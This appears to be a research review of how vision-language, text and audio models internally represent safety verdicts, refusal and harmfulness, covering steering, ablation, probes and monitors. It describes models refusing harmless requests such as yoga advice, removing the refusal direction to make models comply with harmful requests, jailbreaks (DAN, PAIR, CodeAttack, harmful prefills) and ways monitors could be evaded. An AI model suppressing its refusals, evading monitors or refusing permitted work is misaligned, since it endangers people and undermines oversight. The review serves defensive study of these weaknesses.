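The contrast that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues draw between safety verdicts and object identity may not be due to safety. In their models, information for the perception questions also passed through the text after the image, where recovery peaked at 0.96 to 0.97. These questions name the object and ask for a yes or no, while Neo and colleagues asked open-ended questions. Salazar and colleagues found that the text route became important for naming objects once the prompt listed the possible answers. The form of the question, or the older model, could explain the difference.

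Salazar and colleagues' experiments showed that blocking a route can have little effect even when the model uses that route. The text pairs contain a small example. On its own, blocking the final input token's access to the changed word did almost nothing, but when the text after the word was already blocked, adding this block reduced the remaining gap to between 12 and 20 percent. The case against a direct route from the picture therefore also depends on the patching results. If the final input token normally got the verdict directly from the visual tokens, patching the text in between could not have restored most of it.

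### One direction for words and pictures

To see what arrives at the final input token, the researchers computed the difference between its hidden states for the safe and unsafe inputs of each pair, then averaged these differences over all pairs except the one being tested. Adding this average, the verdict direction, to the unsafe input's hidden state restored more than half of the safe verdict starting within one layer of the handoff layer, and all of it at later layers. Random directions of the same length restored at most 5 percent.

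A direction computed only from image pairs also changed the verdicts of text pairs, and vice versa. At the handoff layer, the image and text directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. Directions computed from two random halves of the same set were only slightly more similar, at 0.92 to 0.97.

Since "Yes" always meant safe, the direction might have encoded the answer word rather than safety. The researchers reversed the instruction, so that "Yes" meant unsafe, and added the original direction again at the handoff layer. The verdict moved toward safe, which was now "No", in all 65 pairs in Qwen2.5-VL and in 45 of 47 in Gemma-3. When added two to four layers later, the same direction instead pushed the models toward "Yes", which now meant unsafe. InternVL3 followed the reversed instruction too poorly to be included in this test.

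The models also depend on the verdict direction. Removing it in the five layers around the handoff layer left at most 28 percent of the gap between safe and unsafe inputs, while removing the direction that separates "Yes" from "No" in the output layer left at least 98 percent. The researchers removed the verdict direction at every position from the evidence onward, so this test doesn't show that the final input token is the only position where the direction matters.

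The perception answers appeared at the same depth as the verdict but along a different direction, whose cosine similarity with the verdict direction was −0.40, −0.46 and −0.03 in the three models. Two concepts can therefore be distinguishable even when they share a position and a layer.

A linear probe at the final input token predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC above 0.9 at the handoff layer or somewhat before it. When it did so before the handoff layer, it was one to four layers early in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, up to six in Gemma-3, and up to seven in Muse-Glimmer-30B, a newer model. In those earlier layers, the probe can predict the verdict from the final input token, but patching that token still changes little. This is possible because a probe needs only a consistent difference between safe and unsafe inputs, however small, while a patch has to outweigh everything that later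 layers still bring in from the other positions.

### Hazards the models see but miss

The three models judged a total of 78 unsafe images to be safe. In 61 of these cases, they answered the perception question about the hazard correctly. In 54 of those 61, they also correctly answered "No" for the safe picture, so a habit of answering "Yes" does not explain the result.

The model "saw" the crack only in the sense that the visual tokens contained enough information to recognize it. A question like "Is the helmet cracked?" directs the model to the crack, whereas a request to wear the helmet does not, so the result doesn't show that the model would have mentioned the crack unasked.

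Other benchmarks differ on how common such failures are. *EgoSafe* (2026), which uses first-person recordings, reports that GPT-5 came close to people in describing scenes (85.4 against 88.7 points) but fell further behind in reasoning about their safety (74.6 against 89.9). In the household videos of *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), by contrast, models often missed minor hazards, with visual omission rates of 65.5 percent for Qwen3-VL-30B and 48 percent for GPT-5.1. Reasoning errors became more common when the danger was fatal and easier to see.

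To find where the information was lost, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used correctly judged pairs to compute one hazard direction for the edited region and another for the text after the image. They then measured how far the unsafe picture shifted the hidden states along these directions in the 59 cases where the model detected the hazard but judged both pictures safe. A value of 1 is the average shift in correctly judged pairs. Those pairs score slightly lower in the table because the researchers left each one out when computing the direction used to score it.

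| Position and question | Group | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited region, safety | Judged correctly | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Edited region, safety | Seen but missed | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Text after the image, safety | Judged correctly | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Text after the image, safety | Seen but missed | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Text after the image, perception | Seen but missed | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

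The edited region responded to a missed hazard at least as strongly as to one the model judged correctly. The text tokens after the image hardly responded to the missed hazard when the model had to judge safety, but they did respond when it had to answer the perception question. So the visual tokens contain information about the hazard, and the text tokens can receive it, but most of it does not reach them under the safety instruction. At the final input token, missed hazards produced 13 to 24 percent of the normal shift, compared with 1 to 3 percent for hazards the model did not see.

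Attention from the text to the edited region was also lower in these cases. In Qwen2.5-VL, the region received a median of 0.54 times the attention its size would predict, compared with 1.00 times in correctly judged pairs. The difference was similar in InternVL3 and weaker in Gemma-3. The missed regions were not smaller than the others. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the same places also received little attention in the safe version of the picture, which suggests that the scene and the request determine where the text's attention goes before the hazard can have any influence.

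### Strengthening the weak step

If missing attention causes these failures, adding attention should correct some of them. The researchers first multiplied the attention from the text to the edited region by 16, before the weights were rescaled to sum to one. The models then recognized 19 of the 59 missed hazards as unsafe, compared with 10 when the researchers boosted attention to random visual tokens instead.

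In practice nobody knows in advance where the hazard is. The researchers therefore gave each visual token v a score for how strongly it would push the text toward "unsafe" if the attention heads read only that token:

sᵥ = Σₗ (Oₗ Vₗ xₗᵥ) · dₗ

Here xₗᵥ is the input to attention in layer l at that token, Vₗ and Oₗ are the matrices that turn it into what attention adds at other positions, and dₗ is the hazard direction for the text after the image. The sum runs from the first layer to about the handoff layer. In those layers, they multiplied the attention to the top-scoring 10 percent of visual tokens by 32. If a token normally received 1 percent of the attention, boosting only that token would raise its share to about 24 percent.

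They chose the settings on half of the image pairs and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The totals below are for all three models.

| Method | Pairs judged correctly (of 180) | Missed hazards recovered (of 59) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 66 | – |
| Boost the top-scoring tokens | 93 | 32 |
| Boost random tokens | 74 | 14 |
| Boost all visual tokens | 77 | 12 |
| Stricter decision threshold | 78 | 18 |
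| Steer the final input token toward unsafe | 66 | 14 |

The boost also made the models reject 15 of 142 safe images that they had accepted before, and the stricter threshold made them reject 12. The boost improved the ranking of unsafe inputs above safe ones in two models, raising the AUROC of z from 0.83 to 0.87 in Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.77 to 0.82 in InternVL3. Because it favours tokens pointing toward "unsafe", the boost might also make a model more likely to call any input unsafe, but that alone would not improve the ranking. In Gemma-3 the AUROC rose only from 0.79 to 0.80, so the gain there may come mostly from this general shift toward "unsafe".

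The timing of the boost supports the explanation better than the totals do. The boost recovered only 1 of the 59 hazards when applied to the same tokens in the layers after the handoff. Steering the final input token was also much less effective than repairing the step before it, even though the verdict direction has its full effect at that token. Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to a layer did not show where to edit it. Here, comparing failures with successes revealed the useful place to intervene, which was not where the signal was strongest.

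### Other models, pictures and kinds of answer

After settling on their methods, the researchers wrote 46 new text pairs. On these pairs, the handoff layers were 44, 19 and 25, each within one layer of the original. The three stages also appeared in Gemma-4-26B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, and in smaller Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3 models. Some of these tests were small; Muse-Glimmer-30B, for example, judged only 3 of the 46 new pairs correctly.

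A larger test used 600 pairs from MSSBench, a benchmark that shows each request with a safe picture and an unsafe picture of different scenes. The handoff layers again differed by at most one, and the direction from SSU-Bench changed the verdicts without any adjustment. The attention boost raised the number of correctly judged pairs from 107 to 137 in Qwen2.5-VL, from 72 to 187 in InternVL3 and from 191 to 290 in Gemma-3. In Gemma-3 it also raised the number of safe images judged unsafe from 60 to 95.

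MSSBench is a weaker test of combined hazards than it seems. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that each of its 578 images has the same label for every request paired with it. A model could therefore do well by recognizing dangerous scenes and ignoring the request. SSU-Bench's image pairs are open to a similar objection, since Gemma-3 judged 23 of the 60 unsafe images unsafe even with an empty prompt, but leaving out such pairs shifted each handoff layer by at most one layer. The text pairs are the best safeguard against this shortcut because both inputs contain the same image, so the image alone cannot determine the label.

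All the tracing concerns a yes-or-no verdict requested by a system message, an instruction that an assistant doesn't get in normal use. The researchers partly addressed this by letting the models answer the image-pair requests freely while pushing their hidden states toward "unsafe" at every position after the image. The share of answers with a safety warning rose from 44 to 63 percent in Qwen2.5-VL, from 42 to 60 in InternVL3 and from 53 to 82 in Gemma-3. Random vectors of the same length gave 46 to 48 percent. When asked to use a photograph showing an identity card for a camera listing, Qwen2.5-VL normally called it an excellent choice, but it warned about the card when steered. The verdict direction thus influences ordinary answers, but this doesn't show that the same three stages produce them.

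SSU-Bench has only 117 pairs, and the image results for each model come from 15 to 28 of them. The experiments also require access to hidden states and attention weights, so they cover only open-weight models.

### Reading the final token, the text or the image

A monitor that reads the final input token, the position that decides the verdict, repeats the model's mistakes. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues trained their probe on the correct labels, yet at the last layer it separated safe from unsafe inputs no better than the model's own answer did. On image pairs, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.77 in both InternVL3 and Gemma-3, compared with 0.83, 0.77 and 0.79 for the model's own P(safe). Such a probe adds almost nothing if the model has already given a verdict. Missed hazards still cause a slight shift at this position, so a more cautious monitor can catch some of them, as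 the stricter threshold did with 18.

An earlier layer may be a better choice than the last. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues paired safe and dangerous scenes with requests to describe something or to act, so that only one combination in each group of four was unsafe. A probe that uses only the image or only the text can rank the unsafe combination first in at most half of the groups. At the last prompt token, about a third of the way through the network, a probe ranked it first in 95.8 percent of groups in Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0 percent in the small model SmolVLM2. At the last layer, the figures were 83.1 and 55.6 percent. But the earlier layer does not necessarily contain a finished judgement, because a probe given separately computed states for the image and the text, which had never interacted in the model, still reached 93.0 and 85.9 percent.

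A monitor could read the model's verdict from the text positions after the image, before the model uses it. This would not help much with hazards that the model sees but misses, because the information about them is lost before it reaches the text. The perception results suggest that a monitor could recover this information in the text positions by running the model again with a question about a specific danger. But someone has to know which danger to ask about, and the second run takes far more compute than a probe.

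The visual tokens still contain the missed hazards, so a monitor there could catch what the later positions lose, as Doda's probe did at the words of jailbroken requests. But the causal mask again keeps these tokens from attending to the request that follows them. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues confirmed that changing the request left the hidden states at the visual tokens exactly the same in both of their models. A monitor at the image would therefore have to flag both "Describe this helmet" and "Wear this helmet" or let both through.

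It would also have to find a hazard that may occupy only a few percent of the visual tokens, without the mask that the researchers had. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues averaged over all visual tokens. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 percent, their probes caught 30 to 41 percent of unsafe cases with new images. When they trained a probe on one benchmark and tested it on another, its AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. Changing the threshold could not fix this, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the cases.

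## Steering with directions taken from different positions

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used steering to change safety verdicts, adding a single vector to the hidden state at the final input token. Steering changes the state along one chosen direction, whereas patching copies everything the state contains, including the subject of the request. In experiments on refusal, researchers usually compute the direction at one position and apply it at every position. Such experiments can show how the direction affects the output, but they provide little evidence of where in the prompt the model uses it.

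### Adding a direction and removing it

The starting point for most of this work is the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, the difference r between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless requests at one template token and layer. They computed it from 128 requests of each kind. A researcher can then add r to a hidden state h, or project it out, which is called ablation:

addition: h′ = h + r

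ablation: h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here r̂ is r rescaled to length 1, and r̂ · h is the amount of that direction in the state. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (5, 2) and a harmless average of (1, 2). Then r is (4, 0). Adding r to a harmless state of (1, 3) gives (5, 3), whose first number matches the harmful average. Ablating r from a harmful state of (5, 3) gives (0, 3). Ablation removes the direction entirely, so the first number becomes 0 rather than the 1 that is average for harmless states.

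Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They added the chosen vector in the layer it came from and ablated it in all layers, in both cases at every token position. Ablation made the models answer many harmful requests, and addition made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the vector added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can strain the body.

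The ablation can also be built into the weights, so that no layer can write the direction into a hidden state. On HarmBench, this raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 7B complied with from 7 to 79 percent, and the share for Qwen 72B from 8.5 to 78 percent. With the same change, Llama-2 7B complied with 80 percent of requests without its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, but only 23 percent with it.

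### Why the two positions differ

Template tokens are a convenient place to compute a direction because they are the same in every prompt, so any difference between two groups of prompts at such a token must come from information that attention has moved there. At the request's own tokens, much of the difference comes from the words themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that the state at a harmful word is mostly specific to that word and barely predicts refusal, while a component shared across words and linked to refusal appears at the last tokens before the answer.

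The best template token depends on the model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it uses the fifth token from the end, which marks the end of the user's turn.

There are good reasons to apply the direction at more positions. If a model represents the same concept at several positions, ablating it at one may change nothing. The model also adds a position with every token of its answer, and an intervention on the prompt alone doesn't directly control the states at those new positions, so they can still develop differently. An edit to the weights affects every position anyway.

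If ablating a direction at every position stops a refusal, the refusal depended on that direction at one or more positions, but the result doesn't show which. Researchers have to repeat the ablation at one position at a time to find out. A vector computed at a template token may also have a different effect when applied at a word like "bomb", where the model might never produce that vector itself.

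### Four groups of prompts at two positions

Zhao and colleagues started from the observation that a model may stop refusing a request when the template lacks the marker that closes the instruction. The last instruction token and the final input token can both receive information from the whole request, so the researchers asked how the two positions differ.

In most prompts, harmfulness and refusal go together, so a direction that separates requests about bombs from requests about cakes could represent either. Zhao and colleagues therefore added harmful prompts that the model accepts and harmless prompts that it refuses. None of the prompts contained a jailbreak. The correctly handled prompts defined two clusters of hidden states, and they measured which cluster the mistakes were closer to.

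| Request | Model's response | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the final input token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refuses | defines "refused harmful" | defines "refused harmful" |
| Harmless | complies | defines "accepted harmless" | defines "accepted harmless" |
| Harmful | complies | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless | refuses | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

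The mistakes thus group by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by the model's response at the final input token.

The researchers repeated the measurement at every template token and at the last few tokens of the instruction, averaging over the middle layers. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mistake clustered by harmfulness in all the models. The patching experiments gave a less specific result, with harmful states causing refusals from several positions between the harmful word and the end of the template. The two methods measure different things, so a state can be enough to cause a refusal without falling into the right cluster for every kind of mistake.

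Zhao and colleagues point out that the states at the final input token may also represent harmfulness, and that the model may accept some harmful requests because it represents them as harmless there. The clusters alone cannot rule this out, although the model would then have to represent the same request as harmful at one token and harmless a few tokens later.

### The reply inversion task

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the harmful and harmless cluster centres at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction is the corresponding difference at the end of the template. Adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. Counting refusals therefore cannot show whether the directions represent different concepts.

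Zhao and colleagues needed a task where a model should answer affirmatively if it considers a request harmful. They put the user's instruction between "User wants to" and "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'". The table shows their two worked examples.

| Instruction | Normal answer | After steering on harmfulness | After adding the refusal direction |
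|---|---|---|---|
| make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Steering with the harmfulness direction changes the model's answers as a change of judgement would. Adding the direction makes the model answer that a cake could cause harm, and subtracting it makes the model answer that a bomb could not.

For the refusal direction, the cake example is weak evidence because the model already answered "No" without steering, so a vector with no effect would give the same result. The bomb example is more informative because adding the direction, which normally makes the model more cautious, led it to answer that a request for a bomb could not cause harm. That answer makes little sense if the direction represents danger, but it is expected if the direction raises the probability of negative words such as "No".

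### Refusing or producing refusal words

Zhao and colleagues count "No" as a refusal token in this task, which confused some readers. In a public discussion of the work, one reader argued that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer. By that argument, if the refusal direction mostly produces "No" here, it has failed to cause a refusal, which undermines the claim that it controls refusal.

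The researchers conceded much of this. They replied that "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that it may work shallowly, by directly triggering words that mean refusal in the given context. These words are "I'm sorry" in response to an ordinary request and "No" in a task that allows only two answers. They left open whether models have any concept of declining to answer beyond producing such words. If the task didn't restrict the model to two answers, they expected it to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer something like "No".

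A different kind of refusal gives some support to the shallow reading. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies a direction in Qwen3-1.7B for declining when the model does not know the answer. When this direction was scored against the model's vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", and the next was "there". The model most often begins such replies with these words. The paper did not test whether the safety direction is the same, and it found that a plain difference of means, the method Arditi and colleagues used, also picks up the topic of the questions.

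*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including safety, missing capabilities and unclear requests. The directions differ, yet steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. The paper attributes this to a shared core, with additional components that shape the style of the refusal.

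The yoga example doesn't settle whether the shallow reading is right, even though the model gave a safety reason and not just an apology. Once a model has written that it cannot help, a reason is the natural continuation, and the model may make one up to fit.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a cleaner separation between refusal and moral judgement in OLMo-3-7B. Ablating the refusal direction lowered the model's refusal rate from 25 percent to zero, but its score on judging scenarios as right or wrong hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). This fits the view that the refusal direction is not where the model makes the judgement, though the low starting refusal rate makes this a limited test.

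### What the angle between two directions can show

In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, but they can still affect each other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) shows that later layers can turn a change along one direction into a change along another, even when the two are orthogonal in an earlier layer. The steering results are an example, since adding the harmfulness direction causes refusals.

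Directions from different positions are also hard to compare. Reblitz-Richardson found that hidden states effectively varied in 8 to 15 dimensions at a template token just before the answer (four models), and in more than 33 at the tokens of the text itself (three models). If states at the two positions vary in different parts of the space, directions computed there may be nearly orthogonal whatever they represent. In OLMo-3, even directions that should overlap, because all of them separated moral from neutral text, overlapped no more at the template token than matched random ones could.

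The low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts. The reply inversion task provides better evidence, despite its limits, because it compares the effects of the two directions.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness clusters into a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its hidden state falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. The test set contained three kinds of successful jailbreak and plain requests that the model under study had wrongly refused or accepted.

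Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 were comparable overall, with Latent Guard ahead in some categories. The largest reported difference was on persuasion, where the attacker surrounds a harmful request with reasons to comply. With Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75 percent of these prompts correctly, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard was also good at recognizing harmless requests that the model had refused by mistake.

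The internal states of jailbroken models are consistent with this. The states at the end of the template had moved away from refusal for jailbreaks in general, but for some kinds of jailbreak, the states at the last instruction token still clearly resembled those for harmful prompts. A detector at that token can catch those attacks even when the model fails to refuse, though it missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts.

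When the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models stopped refusing, but the internal signal of harmfulness at this position stayed largely the same. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could therefore avoid building a new monitor for each version. However, the fine-tuning targeted only the models' answers, and a customer who knew about the monitor might find a way to train against it.

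Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness direction varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does. A detector built from requests about weapons and fraud might therefore do worse on a category that its examples did not cover.

### Training both directions to respond

If some jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, a developer could train the model so that refusal and the representation of harmfulness rise together. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this and also extended the analysis to the tokens of the answer.

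They first measured how three successful attacks affect the two directions in layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. DAN asks the model to play a character without rules, CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task, and PAIR, which Leong and colleagues also tested, automatically rewrites the request.

| Attack | Harmfulness at the last instruction token | Refusal at the template token | Both directions during the answer |
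|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | high | low | high |
| PAIR | low | high | high |
| CodeAttack | low | low | weak |

The DAN row matches the account of Zhao and colleagues, but the PAIR row does not, because the model complied even though the refusal direction was active at the template token. At least in this late layer, a high value along this direction does not guarantee a refusal.

Chua and colleagues computed new directions for the answer from the average hidden state over its first 32 tokens. To separate refusal from the topic, they compared refusals with harmful answers to the same requests, which they obtained by ablating the refusal direction. During DAN and PAIR attacks, the states looked like those of ordinary harmful answers, even when the request had not looked harmful. They conclude that the model detects harmful content while writing it. By then, however, the input includes the harmful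 words of the answer, so the request's disguise no longer hides the content. They also measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look stronger than an average would.

The training method adds a penalty at each of the two prompt positions. With p_harm and p_ref as the cosine similarities between the hidden states and the two directions, and m as a target value, the penalty on a harmful prompt is:

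max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

If m were 0.5, a DAN prompt with a harmfulness value of 0.6 and a refusal value of 0.1 would have a penalty of 0.4, all of it because the refusal value is below m. On harmless prompts, the penalty applies to any positive value. A second pair of terms applies the same penalties to the answer. Further terms train the model to refuse in words and to keep its normal behaviour on harmless prompts.

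The formula has a separate term for each direction, and nothing in it makes refusal depend on harmfulness, although Chua and colleagues describe it as coupling the two. Training raises both on the same prompts, and the model may or may not learn a connection between them.

The table gives the results in percent. Attack success is the average over four attacks, and the last column for each model shows how often it refused harmless prompts from XSTest. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same training data as HARC.

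| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | CodeAttack alone | Harmless prompts refused | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | CodeAttack alone | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 |

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning shows that the gain does not come from the data alone. On a second test of unnecessary refusals, HARC's rate was slightly higher than the original model's in Llama (8.1 against 7.4 percent) and lower in Qwen.

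The results are less informative about positions, because training only at the prompt positions or only on the answer reduced attack success about as much on average as training at both, although each variant worked better against different attacks. The main advantage of training at both was fewer unnecessary refusals.

CodeAttack remained difficult to defend against, probably because its prompts produce almost no signal along either direction for the training to strengthen. An attacker with access to the weights could undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade HARC.

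### Readable at layer 8, used at layer 16

A direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in a layer where removing it has almost no effect. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) showed this in models that accept spoken requests through an audio encoder attached to an existing text model. Foo and Lee wanted to know which part of such a model its refusals depend on.

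They turned 588 harmful requests into synthetic speech and paired each with a harmless prompt from the same field. A request to write malware, for example, had a counterpart about how security teams contain it. They measured refusal by the logits z of the first answer token:

G = log Σ e^z (refusal openers) − log Σ e^z (compliance openers)

The refusal openers include "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and the compliance openers include "Sure" and "Here". A higher G means a stronger tendency to refuse. Foo and Lee took the direction from the final input token. For the projector, which connects the encoder to the text model, they used an average over the audio positions instead. They then ablated the direction in one layer at a time, on categories of harm they had not used to compute it. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose text model has 28 layers.

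| Where they removed the direction | Change in G |
|---|---|
| Audio projector | −0.013 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

At layer 16, removing the direction lowered the average G from 6.85 to −0.25, while removing random directions changed it by at most 0.02. The direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.997 in every layer of the text model they tested, including layer 8, so the AUROC alone gave no reason to prefer layer 16.

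Part of the effect comes from how the prompts were phrased. The harmful requests were natural commands, whereas the harmless ones came from a fixed set of templates. With natural harmless prompts from XSTest, the effect shrank to −1.79 at layer 16 and −0.03 at layer 8. Layer 16 still has the larger effect, but three quarters of the headline effect is gone. Foo and Lee also computed directions between two groups of harmless prompts, and ablating these changed G by 0.47 on average and by up to 1.89. A difference between prompts that doesn't involve harm can therefore produce an effect as large as the one that remains. For this reason, they call the direction "refusal-linked" and do not claim that it represents harmfulness.

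The small effect at layer 8 does not prove that the model does not use the early layers, because later layers may compensate when only one layer is missing its direction. Removing the directions in layers 8 to 15 together changed G by −6.01. But this range includes layer 15, where ablation has a large effect on its own, so the test cannot show whether the early layers contribute.

A change in the first token also does not always change the answer. Ablation lowered G by a similar amount in all four models, but it turned 75 percent of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49 percent in Voxtral, 10 percent in Ultravox and none in DeSTA.

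None of these numbers show where in the input the directions have their effect. Foo and Lee computed the text model's directions at the final input token but ablated them at every token, so they compared layers but not positions. In their rescue experiment, they recorded how far the state at the final input token extended along the direction, ablated the direction, and added the recorded amount back at all positions. This restored 95 percent of G, but it does not show that adding the amount back at the final input token alone would have been enough.

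The refusals of spoken requests seem to depend largely on the text model that the audio model was built on. When the researchers ablated a direction computed from written prompts during spoken requests, it had 99 percent of the effect of ablating the audio direction. All the speech was a word-for-word reading of written prompts, so the model may transcribe it internally and then process it as text.

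### Reading two positions instead of one

As in the image experiments, a monitor that reads only the final input token tends to repeat the model's mistakes. It would probably miss the harmful requests that models accepted in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, even though the states at the last instruction token still resembled those for harmful requests.

An operator who reads both tokens can also compare harmfulness with refusal. High harmfulness with low refusal suggests that a request has got past the model's safety training. If refusal is high but harmfulness is low, the model is probably about to turn down a harmless request, and the operator may want to correct the refusal instead of blocking the request. Reading both tokens takes almost no extra compute, and the operator can locate them because they know where the template resumes.

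An alarm triggered by a signal at either the last instruction token or the template token would cover more attacks than one that checks a single position. Chua and colleagues found a signal for DAN prompts at the last instruction token and for PAIR prompts at the template token. They found none for CodeAttack at either position, and only a weak one during the answer.

The last instruction token has its own weakness because the attacker chooses it. If a prompt ends with an optimized suffix or a paragraph of harmless text, the last token of that addition becomes the last instruction token. Even without an attack, a reading taken there may depend on trivial features of the text. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained the same kind of small model many times from different random starting points. In 71 of 75 pretraining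 runs, the identity of the last instruction token explained how far the state there extended along a harm direction. If the harmful examples used to build a monitor mostly end in a full stop and the harmless ones in a question mark, the monitor may learn the punctuation. A developer can check for this by adding or removing the final punctuation mark and seeing whether the score changes.

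## What probes can read at each position

Latent Guard reads the last instruction token, which an attacker can choose. An operator can avoid this weakness by adding fixed tokens to the sequence and reading the hidden state there. Probes on added tokens can detect harmful answers, lies and hidden goals, and in some tests they do so almost without error. But a probe only reads hidden states, so even a perfect probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

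### How researchers train and test a probe

A researcher trains a probe on the hidden states that many harmful and harmless requests produce at one position and layer. Many probes are logistic regressions, which turn the weighted sum of a hidden state h into an estimated probability that the request is harmful:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for the harmful examples and low for the harmless ones. The language model itself does not change.

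A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. With fewer training examples than that, a linear probe can usually separate two groups perfectly even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test the probe on examples that were not used to train it.

AUROC is the share of harmful-harmless pairs in the test set in which the harmful example scores higher. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2. One of the six pairs is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC is calculated without the threshold that a monitor needs. A threshold chosen on one kind of text may be far too high for another, even if the probe still ranks harmful examples above harmless ones. Some studies therefore report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1 percent.

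A held-out test cannot reveal a shortcut that works equally well on the training and test examples. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) trained probes to distinguish prompts with a malicious instruction from prompts without one. The first probes scored 1.000 because the harmless prompts were shorter. With harmless prompts of matching length, accuracy fell to between 0.87 and 0.99. Testing on data from a different source reveals more of these shortcuts.

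A probe can pass all these tests and still read something that has almost no effect on the output, like Foo and Lee's direction at layer 8.

### A header in the middle of an answer

Many models refuse a harmful request at the start of an answer but will continue a harmful answer that someone else has begun. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) found that prefilling 25 tokens of a harmful answer lowered the refusal rate from about 100 percent to below 10 percent.

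One method reinserts the assistant header while the model is writing. In the running example, the header is the template tokens at positions 11 to 15. The operator pauses the answer at regular intervals, appends these tokens, and reads the hidden state at "assistant" with a linear probe. The operator then discards them and lets the answer continue. Because the model has already processed the earlier tokens, a check takes about 25 milliseconds, even after 10,000 tokens. A separate classifier that rereads the whole answer takes nearly 500 milliseconds.

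The researchers trained the probe on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations. They cut each answer to 500 tokens and took a hidden state every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 training examples. Another 3,000 conversations provided 60,000 examples for validation. The harmless answers came from two public datasets, WildChat and WildJailbreak. According to the appendix, the harmful answers came from a GPT model they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

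Validation accuracy exceeded 99.5 percent in every model family tested, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. Probes on the last generated token did worse in every family and at every layer.

Of the tokens inserted in Llama-3.1-8B, "assistant" usually worked best, sometimes better than the final token of the complete header. Any special token from the header, or "assistant" on its own, worked far better than a line break. The exact place inside the layer mattered less. In Gemma-2-9B, probes at six points within a layer all reached more than 96 percent.

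### Long harmful prefills

For the main test, the researchers used the fine-tuned GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They gave other models the first part of each answer, up to 2,500 tokens, and checked whether each defence stopped the rest. In all nine open models, the probe detected close to 100 percent of the harmful answers, however much of the answer the model was given.

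The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens, on requests from two test sets. The last column shows each detector's false alarm rate on the harmless XSTest prompts. "Deep alignment" means training the model to refuse partway through an answer, and "self-defence" means asking the model whether its answer so far is harmful.

| Method | AdvBench: stopped | HEx-PHI: stopped | XSTest: false alarms |
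|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.4% | 1.3% | – |
| Deep alignment | 58.1% | 47.0% | – |
| Self-defence | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
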